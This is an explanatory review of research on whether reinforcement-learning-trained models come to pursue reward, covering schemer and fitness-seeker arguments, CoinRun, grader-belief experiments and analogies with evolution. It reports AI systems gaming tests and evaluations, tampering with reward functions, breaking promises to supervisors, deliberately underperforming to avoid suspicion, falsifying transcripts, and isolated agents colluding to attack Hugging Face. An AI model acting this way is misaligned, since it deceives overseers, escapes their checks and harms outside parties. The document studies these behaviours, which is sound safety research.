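The framework can't predict which motive will appear when all three behave equally well in training. Redwood Research therefore considers "implicit priors", features that make some motives easier for training to find or keep. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies in every situation, so many different tasks can reinforce it. A schemer also has to reason that a high score serves its long-term goal. Since that reasoning never changes what it does in training, training may gradually weaken the reasoning until the model is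 a fitness-seeker.

Reward is only one thing a fitness-seeker might aim at. Under clipping, a very high return reinforces an action no more than a moderately high one does. Suppose a safe action always earns just enough for the largest permitted update, while a gamble earns four times as much half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble earns twice as much on average, so a model that aims at return will take it. But a model that aimed at keeping its influence would choose the safe action, because it gets the largest update every time.

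Redwood Research also suggests an "honest test" to distinguish a model that cares only about reward in the current episode from one that aims at influence. The developers credibly offer the model full control over its own reward in an isolated setting, and tell it that taking the reward may prevent its deployment. The model that cares only about reward should accept, and the one that aims at influence should refuse. The test depends on the model believing the offer, and a model that has learned how developers usually treat misbehaviour has good reason to doubt it.

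*Physics of RL* turns part of the framework into equations. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The average reward in an environment is then

pa + (1 − p)b,

where p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, a is their average reward and b is the average reward of the others, which depends on skills specific to that environment. Training can change all three numbers.

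Suppose a stays at 0.9, while b starts at 0.1 and improves with practice. Suppose also that p, the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, starts at one in 1,000, and that policy gradient updates both p and b with the same learning rate. In a single environment, p grows only to about one in 990 by the time b catches up with a. Reward-seeking did better until then, but like the one-in-a-million action, it was too rare to get much reinforcement.

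The outcome changes if there are many environments and reward-seeking transfers fully between them while specific skills don't transfer at all. The push toward reward-seeking is then multiplied by the number of environments. With just under 100 environments, reward-seeking accounts for half of all attempts before the specific skills catch up. If only one attempt in 10,000 is reward-seeking at first, it takes just under 1,000 environments to reach that share. The full model has a similar pattern, and *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

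This result directly challenges the exploration argument, because it shows how a rare way of thinking can spread when it is useful in almost every environment. But the result depends on assumptions about what carries over between environments. Skills such as arithmetic are also useful in many environments and involve no thought of reward. If they spread as easily as reward-seeking, it loses its advantage. *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details of its model seriously and proposes measuring these quantities in small language models.

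Among models that aim at reward, *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes those that care only about the current episode from those that also care about the rewards of other copies of themselves. Suppose a model exploits a flaw in one episode, and in a separate episode its trainers reward it for confessing. A model with the narrower aim will confess, but one with the wider aim may lose that reward by keeping quiet so that other copies can go on exploiting the flaw. Training with many episodes linked in this way should therefore favour the narrower aim, unless the model hides the wider one until training is over. For near-future models that pursue reward, the essay tentatively gives a 55% chance to the narrower aim, 25% to the wider aim hidden during training, and 20% to the wider aim pursued openly.

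*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the framework leaves out a model's reflection on its own motives, which might be the main influence on them. It also predicts that motives will change during deployment as models gain memory and communicate with one another. Those changes could make a model more or less interested in reward after the last training update.

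## What do experiments show about whether trained models pursue reward?

During training, a model that aims at reward can behave exactly like one that aims at the task. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to test the model where reward and the task require different actions, and see which it follows. If it follows reward, the experimenter also needs to know why. The model could be acting out of habit, using reward as a means to some other goal, or pursuing reward for its own sake, though Turner thinks this last possibility is unlikely.

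These explanations predict different behaviour, roughly as follows. The "grader" is whatever assigns the score, whether a program, a person or another model.

| What drives the model | If reward and task come apart | If the model comes to believe that the grader rewards something new | If a high score stops serving any further purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal that merely accompanied reward in training | Pursues that goal, whatever it earns | No change | No change |
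| Habits that scored well in training | Repeats familiar tricks | Little change | No change |
| A high score as a means | Pursues the score, in new ways if necessary | Changes with the belief | Loses interest in the score |
| Reward for itself | Pursues the score, in new ways if necessary | Changes with the belief | Still pursues the score |

### When the coin moved

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train agents on levels that varied in layout but always had the coin at the far right. The agents earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored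 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The coin carries the reward wherever it is, so moving it can't show whether an agent aims at coins or at reward. The agents seem to have aimed at neither. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agents ran through it all 114 times they reached it. They left the spot where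 the critic's estimates were highest, so they were not following those estimates either.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it, and more variety helped further. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find coins anywhere. Small changes matter because an agent that runs past a coin loses reward, so the policy gradient pushes it toward the coin in every altered level. Rare conflicts can decide what a network learns, but they favour the task only if the reward is right in those cases. In the earlier example of coding exercises, the 2% of tests that were faulty pushed a network away from the task.

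The CoinRun experiments are clear evidence that a correct reward can produce an agent with a different goal. They are much weaker evidence about language models, because the CoinRun agents saw only the pixels of a game, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins.

### Gaming a task and tampering with reward

Language models often score highly without doing the task their designers intended. Turner argues in a later essay on his site, TurnTrout, that this doesn't contradict his 2022 claim, because people use "reward hacking" for two things. One is *specification gaming*, in which a model finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test outputs into a program instead of computing them. The other is *reward optimization*, in which a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps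 by overwriting the function that computes it. Turner thinks almost all the reward hacking that researchers have observed is specification gaming.

Turner's main evidence comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead the language model Claude, step by step, from gaming tasks to altering its own reward function. By Turner's account, Claude altered the function in 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the function was clearly broken. He would expect a rate this low, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent to reward. A model might leave its reward function alone because it doesn't consider altering it or because it predicts that the change would be noticed.

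Ordinary gaming spreads to new tasks more easily. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes small language models that learned to cheat in a toy environment and then cheated on other programming problems. On LeetCode, a set of fairly hard algorithm problems, 14% of one model's solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats, and two other models reached 10%. The rates were higher on an easier benchmark, probably because a successful cheat is easier to write there. We can't tell from the rates alone whether these models were carrying over a habit or looking for a high score.

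Training on hacks can also change behaviour unrelated to tests. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, found that rewarding models for behaviour their developers did not intend can lead to misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training (cited in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). Telling the model during training that the hacks are acceptable, a method called "inoculation prompting", partly prevents this.

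This result matters for safety, but it is weak evidence that the models aim at reward, because a harmful answer to an unrelated question doesn't raise any score. The effect of inoculation prompting suggests that the models learned something from the hacks about what sort of system they were, and learned something else when the same hacks were explained differently. The misaligned behaviour may also depend on how often hacking succeeds. OpenAI ran some of the same tests on a version of its o3 model from partway through training and found no misaligned behaviour, but that model had rarely managed to hack its training tasks.

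### Cheating when no reward is at stake

An evaluation normally doesn't update a model's weights, so a model that cheats in one gets no reward in the technical sense. Some models cheat anyway. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests.

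| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. The cheating shows that the model's tendency to game tests persisted after training, but not whether the model cared about the score. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat.

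A more serious case followed in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the evaluation. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The investigators concluded that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", not by a wish to steal answers.

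This is better evidence that agents were pursuing a score. Agents that merely had a habit of looking for answers would have stopped once they had them. These agents kept working on what they thought the scorer would accept. Their belief about the scorer was false, so the belief itself must have guided them.

This still doesn't show that the agents valued a high score for its own sake. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer requires a choice between reward and the task, and an agent with an impossible task never faces that choice. Some agents also ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to gain information for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would normally avoid. But some of the agents that took these risks believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose.

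Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They used AI agents for much of the analysis and describe those agents as often unreliable, so their account of the motive is a careful interpretation of an incomplete record.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested reward-seeking more directly by changing what models believe about their graders. A capable model may recognize a grader preference stated in the prompt as a test, so they didn't rely on that method. When they tried it, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style.

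Instead, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python code) while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The documents never describe how AI models respond to the preferences, so that the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then do the same programming tasks.

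If R is the share of programs that use list comprehensions, the measure of reward-seeking is

Δ = logit R(grader for, users against) − logit R(grader against, users for),

where logit R is log[R/(1 − R)]. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The logit scale keeps a shift visible when R is already close to 0 or 1.

The experiment has to put graders and users in conflict. Otherwise, a model whose only goal is to please users might read that graders reward list comprehensions, infer that users like them too, and write more of them. Similarly, in an early version of the experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted them.

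To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version that should have favoured users leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, which may explain the method's error.

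They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks and three features of programming style. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader when the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The results changed much less between checkpoints when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so a better ability to absorb documents is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

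The researchers also used documents about honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish the job without the tool. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
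|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief about the grader multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. But the late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie for the grader. Most of the difference comes from the copy that became honest after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. That is still worrying, because it suggests that the model's honesty depended on its belief about what the grader rewarded.

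The same method can test whether models that cheat have learned only particular tricks. Redwood Research trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by editing the test files. When this model learned from documents whether the grader favored list comprehensions, its use of them shifted by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, similar training increased the shift from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a model that had only memorized that trick would not be expected to change its programming style. The result is good evidence against explaining all reward hacking as a collection of narrow habits.

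But o3 came from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. When a model responds to a grader's taste in programming style, it doesn't have to choose between reward and the task, because the program can work in either style.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* comes closer to that choice. It directly instructs o3 checkpoints to output one kind of number while hinting that the opposite kind earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the finished o3, which had gone through safety training. The late checkpoint sometimes did so even when told that this would be misaligned or that people would review its reasoning if it did. It sometimes decided that the threat of review was a bluff. But the model considered many interpretations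 of each prompt, so it may not have taken the instruction or the hint at face value.

### Reflexes in everyday use

A model might pursue reward in a test but behave differently in real work. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "flexible reward-pursuit" from "reward-instilled reflexes", which are habits that were rewarded in training and persist when they no longer make sense. The post's example is Anthropic's Claude Opus, which tends to make its work look more successful than it is. The model readily agrees that users dislike this, but it keeps doing it. A model trying to satisfy its users, or even to fool them, should change its behaviour when it learns that this annoys them.

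One of the researchers behind the document experiments objected that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants, and that they regularly cheat in ordinary programming work too. The post's author accepts the experimental result and says that both kinds of behaviour exist, which seems the best reading of the evidence. The document experiments show models pursuing reward flexibly on tasks that resemble training, and Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as something that can vary between kinds of task. A model could also follow a grader's preferences while ignoring a user's annoyance, since the two are different.

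### What a model's written reasoning can show

Many language models write out a "chain of thought" before they act, which seems a natural place to look for motives. It can show that a model is thinking about its grader. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that o3 wrote increasingly about rewards, graders and monitoring during reinforcement learning, even on tasks where its reasoning did not get longer. A chain of thought can also reveal a specific belief, such as the Hugging Face agents' false belief about the scorer. Researchers can then test whether changing that belief changes the behaviour.

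But we can conclude little from a model not mentioning its grader. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they took such actions without writing about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

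Later training makes a clean chain of thought even harder to interpret. In one test, a model can avoid penalties by falsifying a log. The late o3 checkpoint behaved badly in 95.2% of cases and reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9%. In the finished o3, the figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned not to write such reasoning down. Records of actions can also mislead. In the Hugging Face incident, agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts investigators checked.

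When a model writes about reward, its words can fit several motives. Turner lists four readings of the sentence "To get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about how AIs think, seeking reward in order to achieve something else, or seeking reward for its own sake. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had gained access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that gives up part of its score to avoid suspicion isn't simply maximizing a number, but we can't tell from its words what it was protecting.

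Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. Suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation helped to produce the behaviour, which researchers couldn't have established by reading the representation alone. The experiment leaves open whether the model sought reward as an end or as a means to something else.

### An end or a means?

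Researchers disagree about what the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour implies. In the discussion of the toy environment, one commenter argued that only a model that cares about reward in the current episode would take such obvious bait, because a model with a long-term plan would avoid revealing its misalignment to its developers. The post's author replied that the model had so far been trained only for capability, so nothing had taught it that looking misaligned would have bad consequences. A model that first sought reward for the sake of some other goal might also come to seek it by habit, without thinking about that goal each time. In the author's view, "we can't tell what it is".

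Turner has said what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a system that, given the choice between getting more reward without doing the task and doing the task without the extra reward, chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. This tendency would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that encouraged it. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving the grader.

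None of these experiments meets that standard. The Hugging Face agents tried to deceive the scorer but didn't have the required choice. The toy environment offers something like that choice, but a model can follow the hint without interfering with the grader. Turner's last condition may be too strict, since he also says that reward optimization includes choosing actions simply because they maximize reward. The standard is also too weak to establish motive, because a model that pursued high scores only to protect some other goal could meet every condition.

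To separate these motives, researchers would have to change what a high score leads to, as in Redwood Research's "honest test", where a model that takes the reward may lose its deployment. The researcher who built the toy environment doubts that this would work on the late o3 checkpoint. Almost any prompt that touched on reward led the model to speculate at length about what its testers wanted it to think, and what it wrote contains support for nearly any motive.

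## How far do the biological results carry over to gradient descent?

Experiments have not yet shown what trained models aim at, and many arguments about future models rely on a comparison with human evolution. We can use Grafen's proofs to check that comparison because their assumptions are explicit. Each assumption has a rough counterpart in training with a policy gradient.

| Assumption in Grafen's proofs | Counterpart in training | Does it hold? |
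|---|---|---|
| No mutation | Updates contain no systematic error | On average, if the program computes the gradient correctly |
| Fair meiosis | Every weight follows the same loss | Yes, for one network with one loss |
| One pattern of inheritance | Every weight carries over to the next step, apart from its update | Yes |
| The same problem for everyone | Each action competes only with others possible in the same situation | Yes, on average |
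| No effect of one individual's phenotype on another's success | An action's value doesn't depend on what the policy or other networks do | Often not |

The fourth assumption holds better in training than in nature. A bird born in a rich territory may raise many young regardless of its genes. An action on an easy task may also get a high reward, but the average update depends only on differences in reward between actions in the same situation.

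### Variants, small steps and mixtures

Selection can only multiply variants that already exist. Gradient descent moves the weights toward a network that nobody has ever run.

Policy gradient methods are closer to selection because they learn about actions only by trying them. If there are two actions with rewards r₁ and r₂, and the policy takes the first with probability p, the average update to the log-odds of the first is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂). This is the covariance between taking that action and reward. The Price equation contains the same kind of covariance, and under certain approximations selection and gradient-based learning follow the same equations.

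But this update spreads rare advantageous variants much more slowly than natural selection does. In the Price equation, the covariance (divided by mean fitness) gives the change in frequency. Here it gives the change in log-odds, which hardly affects the probability of a rare action. If an action has a reward of 1.1 and the alternative has a reward of 1, raising the action's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred takes about ten million updates when each update adds the gradient to the log-odds. An allele with the same advantage would take about a hundred generations. Grafen's "potential for positive selection" concerns whether a better phenotype would spread if it were present. In training, a better action can have this potential and still not spread in any run of practical length.

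Both processes also need small steps to bring an immediate improvement. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, a and b, the target is 1, and the loss is (1 − ab)². If both weights are zero, changing either one alone leaves the loss the same, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never moves them. (Engineers avoid this by starting from random weights.) The closest biological results are therefore those for weak selection, which count only first-order effects.

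The same network shows a problem that training avoids because it has no sexual recombination. Weights of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a loss of zero, but a child that took one weight from each would output −1 and have a loss of 4. Averaging the two networks would give (0, 0) and a loss of 1. Ordinary training has no such step, because it keeps one set of weights and starts each update where the last one ended. It therefore has no counterpart to the sickle-cell equilibrium, where the fittest people cannot reliably pass on their genotype. If the loss is a fixed, smooth function, the gradient is exact and the steps are small enough, the loss never rises. There is no such guarantee for mean fitness under evolution, even in a constant environment. Birch's distinction between mean and individual fitness also disappears in training, because there is only one network.

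### Training without a common function to climb

Under fair meiosis, selection on all of an animal's genes favors the same outcome, much as training on a single loss adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce the same quantity. But engineers often train different parts on different losses. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network produces fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones. In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) treat such systems as games between the parts and point out that the combined updates generally don't follow the gradient of any single function.

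In the simplest example, one player controls a number x and receives xy, while the other controls y and receives −xy. The first player's gradient is y and the second's is −x. Suppose they start at (x, y) = (1, 0) and, at each step, both simultaneously change their numbers by 0.1 times their gradients. The first player's gradient is initially zero, so x stays at 1, while the second player moves y to −0.1. The next step takes them to (0.99, −0.2). The point (x, y) circles the origin about once every 63 steps, and each circuit takes it about 37% farther out.

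With extremely small steps, they would return to (1, 0) after each circuit. No function can rise all the way round, because it would need two different values at (1, 0). The outward drift doesn't change this, because it comes only from taking straight steps along a curve. Each step is at right angles to the radius, so it ends slightly farther from the origin. With steps of 0.01, the distance grows by about 3% per circuit.

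Changing the update rule can change where the players end up. Ordinary momentum, which repeats part of the previous step, doesn't make them settle, according to *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024). The "extragradient" method does make them settle, according to *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (2019). The players calculate where a normal step would take them, then move from their original positions using the gradients at that new point. From (1, 0) they go to (0.99, −0.1), which is slightly closer to the origin, and they eventually converge to it. At the origin, a player neither gains nor loses by moving alone, as with hawks and doves at their equilibrium.

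Players with opposed interests can still descend a common function. Suppose one player controls x and wants x² + y² to be small, while the other controls y and wants it to be large. Balduzzi and colleagues show that both players then descend x² − y², because neither player's best direction depends on what the other does. They call games with a common function *potential games*.

The contest over a shared resource is also a potential game. Both players' gradient steps climb

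q₁ + q₂ − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂,

which is highest when each chooses an effort of ⅓. Yet this function is neither player's payoff, and it isn't their total payoff, which is highest when the efforts add up to ½. Finding a function that training climbs therefore doesn't show that anyone benefits from the climb.

### Opponents, learned rewards and self-made data

In self-play, a network trains against copies of itself, so the best move depends on how it currently plays. A Go program that plays itself wins about half its games however strong it becomes, so its win rate doesn't measure whether it is improving. Similarly, an established population always has an invasion fitness of zero.

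Frequency dependence can also arise when the reward is learned alongside the policy. Suppose a reward model, a network that predicts what people will like, scores a chatbot's answers. Let x be how much more the chatbot flatters people than they want, and let y be the reward model's bonus for flattery. The chatbot flatters more when the bonus is positive. People complain when there is too much flattery, so retraining lowers the bonus in proportion to x. These are the equations of the xy game, and they make the chatbot alternate between flattery and bluntness. This is only an illustration, since many other things influence real reward models. Developers can restore a fixed target by freezing the reward model, but its mistakes then go uncorrected.

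A policy's actions determine which situations it meets, so it can change its own training problem even with no opponent and a fixed reward. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) shows that this affects a very common training method.

Suppose an episode has up to two choices. With probability p, the policy makes the right first choice and reaches the second. There it makes the right choice with probability q and earns 1. Everything else earns nothing. If the engineer discounts rewards by 0.9 per step, the expected discounted reward is 0.9pq. Its gradient, in terms of the log-odds of the two right choices, is

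0.9p(1 − p)q and 0.9pq(1 − q).

The usual method discounts the rewards that follow a choice but gives late choices the same weight as early ones. (The cart-pole loss has this form.) Its updates are

0.9p(1 − p)q and pq(1 − q).

No single function has these updates as its slopes. If one did, the first update would change with the second log-odds at the same rate as the second update changes with the first log-odds, but the two rates are 0.9p(1 − p)q(1 − q) and p(1 − p)q(1 − q).

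The failure does no harm here because both updates are positive, so p and q keep rising toward the best policy, p = q = 1. A process can increase a quantity without following its gradient. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of undiscounted reward. In this example, the bias makes the update for the first choice 10% too small.

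In another example from Nota and Thomas, the same method leads to the worst possible policy. The policy chooses between A and B twice, but one weight sets the probability of choosing A both times. At the first choice, A earns a reward of 1 and B earns −1. At the second, A earns −2 followed by 100, while B earns 2 followed by −100. Always choosing A therefore earns 99, and always choosing B earns −99.

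Suppose the engineer sets the discount factor to zero, so that only immediate rewards count. The first choice pushes the weight toward A with a strength of 2p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of A, and the second pushes it toward B with a strength of 4p(1 − p), so the policy moves toward always choosing B. That is the worst policy for both total reward and the discounted objective, which counts only the first reward. Zero is an extreme discount factor, but Nota and Thomas say one can build similar examples with a factor of 0.99 and longer episodes. The shared weight stands for any network that can't fully separate its responses to different situations.

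Nota and Thomas also checked eight algorithms in a popular software library. All eight left out the extra discounting of late choices, and only one of the accompanying papers mentioned this. The proof does not necessarily cover all eight. PPO, for example, collects a batch of data and follows the gradient of a function built from that batch, so it does have a function to climb at each stage, but that function changes when the updated policy produces the next batch. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that such methods work well in practice and say that nobody knows exactly why.

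### Which unit would be the maximizer?

Gardner and Grafen count a group as a maximizing agent only if there is no selection within it. The same condition can help us decide what the maximizer in an AI system might be.

The smallest candidate for the individual is a single response. If one score covers the whole response, every word in it gets the same reinforcement, and the words don't compete with each other. But a response is behaviour, something an individual produces, so it is more like a clutch of eggs than the bird that laid them.

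The natural counterpart of an organism is a single model. If all its weights are trained on the same loss, no part can gain at the expense of the rest. Training one part on a different loss, such as one that rewards finding surprises, makes conflict between the parts possible again. But knowing that the parts don't conflict isn't enough to tell us what the model will pursue, as the CoinRun experiments showed.

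Whether a team of agents qualifies depends on how the engineer assigns the rewards. In the earlier groups of four, helping reduces the helper's score by 1 and adds 2 to the group's, shared equally. Helping spreads in a clonal group of animals because all four members carry the same genes. Training four copies of one network does not always have this effect. If each copy's own score reinforces its actions, an act of help reduces that score by 0.5, and training makes all four copies less helpful. If the team's total reinforces every copy's actions, the same act adds 1, and training makes them more helpful. If the reward is a weighted average of the two, helping increases when the total has more than a third of the weight.

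Sharing weights is not enough to produce the cooperation that sharing genes produces. A biological clone's number of offspring already includes the effect of its sisters' help, whereas an ordinary policy gradient treats the other copies' actions as part of the environment.

A common reward can also turn separately trained agents into a team, much as policing does in an insect colony. This approach has the same weakness that Gardner and Grafen found in groups of unrelated animals. If the team earns a reward only when two agents both change their behaviour, an agent that changes alone gets no reinforcement. Agents that share weights can both change in one update, but they still have to happen to try the new behaviour at the same time.

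At the largest scale, developers select between models by training several and choosing which to release. Training still shapes each model, and it can favour different things from the developer's choice. For example, training might reward passing tests while the developer looks for honest reports. The result may be a compromise, as with traits that spread through selection between groups.

The developer's choice is also weak compared with training. Choosing one model out of 20 supplies about 4.3 bits of optimization in the measure that Hubinger and colleagues use, while they imagine training supplying 1,000. The effect of the developer's choice could grow over many rounds of selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, responds to Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems. Whether it does depends partly on who does the selecting. A developer can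 reject a model for being selfish, but models that could copy themselves would not have to pass that test.

### Is human evolution evidence about AI?

Nate Soares (2022) argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that humans don't optimize for inclusive fitness. He asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that served your fitness equally well by calculation, and whether you would stop loving your children if they gave up their genomes and moved to silicon. He separately argues that if an AI cared about what is good only in the way that humans care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He expects any mismatch between the AI's goals and ours to grow as the AI gains more power to pursue its own.

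The first claim is well supported, and it is enough to refute the idea that selection for a quantity always produces something that aims at that quantity. The second needs a further argument about how far a capable system would push a mismatch between its aims and what it was selected for, which Soares concedes is more open to dispute.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) rejects the comparison altogether. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment doesn't. Pope argues that evolution adjusts only genomes, and each brain then learns from scratch. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Death erased most of that learning until culture began to pass some of it on. If even a ten-thousandth survived, culture would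 advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable wasted learning to recover, because they already put most of their computation into training one large model.

*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's history misleading, particularly his claim that animals lose everything they learn when they die. This criticism matters for predictions of a sudden jump in ability, but less for whether a trained system aims at what its trainers reward.

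Pope argues that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs. A brain that grows up with cheeseburgers and contraceptives is like a network trained from scratch on new data, rather than a trained network moved to a new environment. This is a good objection to treating every modern habit as a failure to generalize. It works less well for contraception, because many people had already grown up when the pill appeared and used it to get what they already wanted.

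Pope adds that once we understand why something happened to humans, and know that the cause is absent in AI, we have no reason to cite evolution. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope's principle is reasonable for a particular cause, such as the sudden accumulation of culture. But proxies can also take hold because different aims led to the same behaviour during selection or training. That cause is present in AI too, and it affected the CoinRun agents, which have no second level of learning.

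### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, questions whether evolution selected humans for fitness. He imagines a breeder who likes light-coloured moths and starts with 100 of them. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two light alleles breed, three quarters of the 48 with one, and half of the 16 with none, which raises the light allele's frequency from 60% to 67.5%. Light alleles have the higher fitness, but the breeder was selecting for lightness, and fitness only measures how strong that selection was.

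The traits that natural selection favours keep changing. Factory soot gave dark moths better camouflage, and cleaner air later favoured light ones. Some bacteria benefit from making a toxin and its antidote until all their surviving neighbours are immune. Selection then favours dropping the toxin, and later the antidote, until making both is an advantage again. Sotala infers that evolution never trained humans toward one constant goal. An AI trained on a constant criterion should therefore learn it more reliably. He also doubts that humans have strayed far from what selection did favour, since many people still want children. He cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them.

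A commenter on Sotala's essay replied that the wild moths differ from the breeder's because the breeder's taste decided which moths reproduced, whereas survival and reproduction decided which colour spread in the wild. The target of training can shift in the same way. A program that learns Go by self-play may first gain from a tactic that beats weak opponents, then lose that gain when its opponents learn to defend against it. Sotala answered that winning remains the goal throughout, whereas the bacteria face selection for opposite traits.

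The biological theorems support part of each position. Grafen's links use the same maximand for every trait, whether moths are becoming darker or lighter. But Metz and colleagues' theorem shows that traits need not have a fixed ranking when success depends on others. Go is like the bacteria in this respect, since winning remains the criterion while the moves that achieve it change.

But a constant criterion doesn't justify Sotala's optimism about AI, since the reward in CoinRun never changed. Like Turner, another commenter pointed out that selection can't distinguish between aims that lead to the same behaviour, and expected the simplest of those aims to emerge.

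In the same discussion, Sotala accepts a weaker version of the argument from evolution, that a goal can persist after its consequences have changed. He rejects the stronger version, that the evolutionary record shows an AI's behaviour will by default depart catastrophically from its training. This is a fair reading, because the human case shows that a departure is possible but does not show how large it will usually be.

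*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* answers Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by comparing training to breeding. Unlike natural selection, both involve a person who can inspect the results and change the criterion. But a breeder still judges animals by what they do, and a dog that obeys from affection may be hard to distinguish from one that obeys for food.

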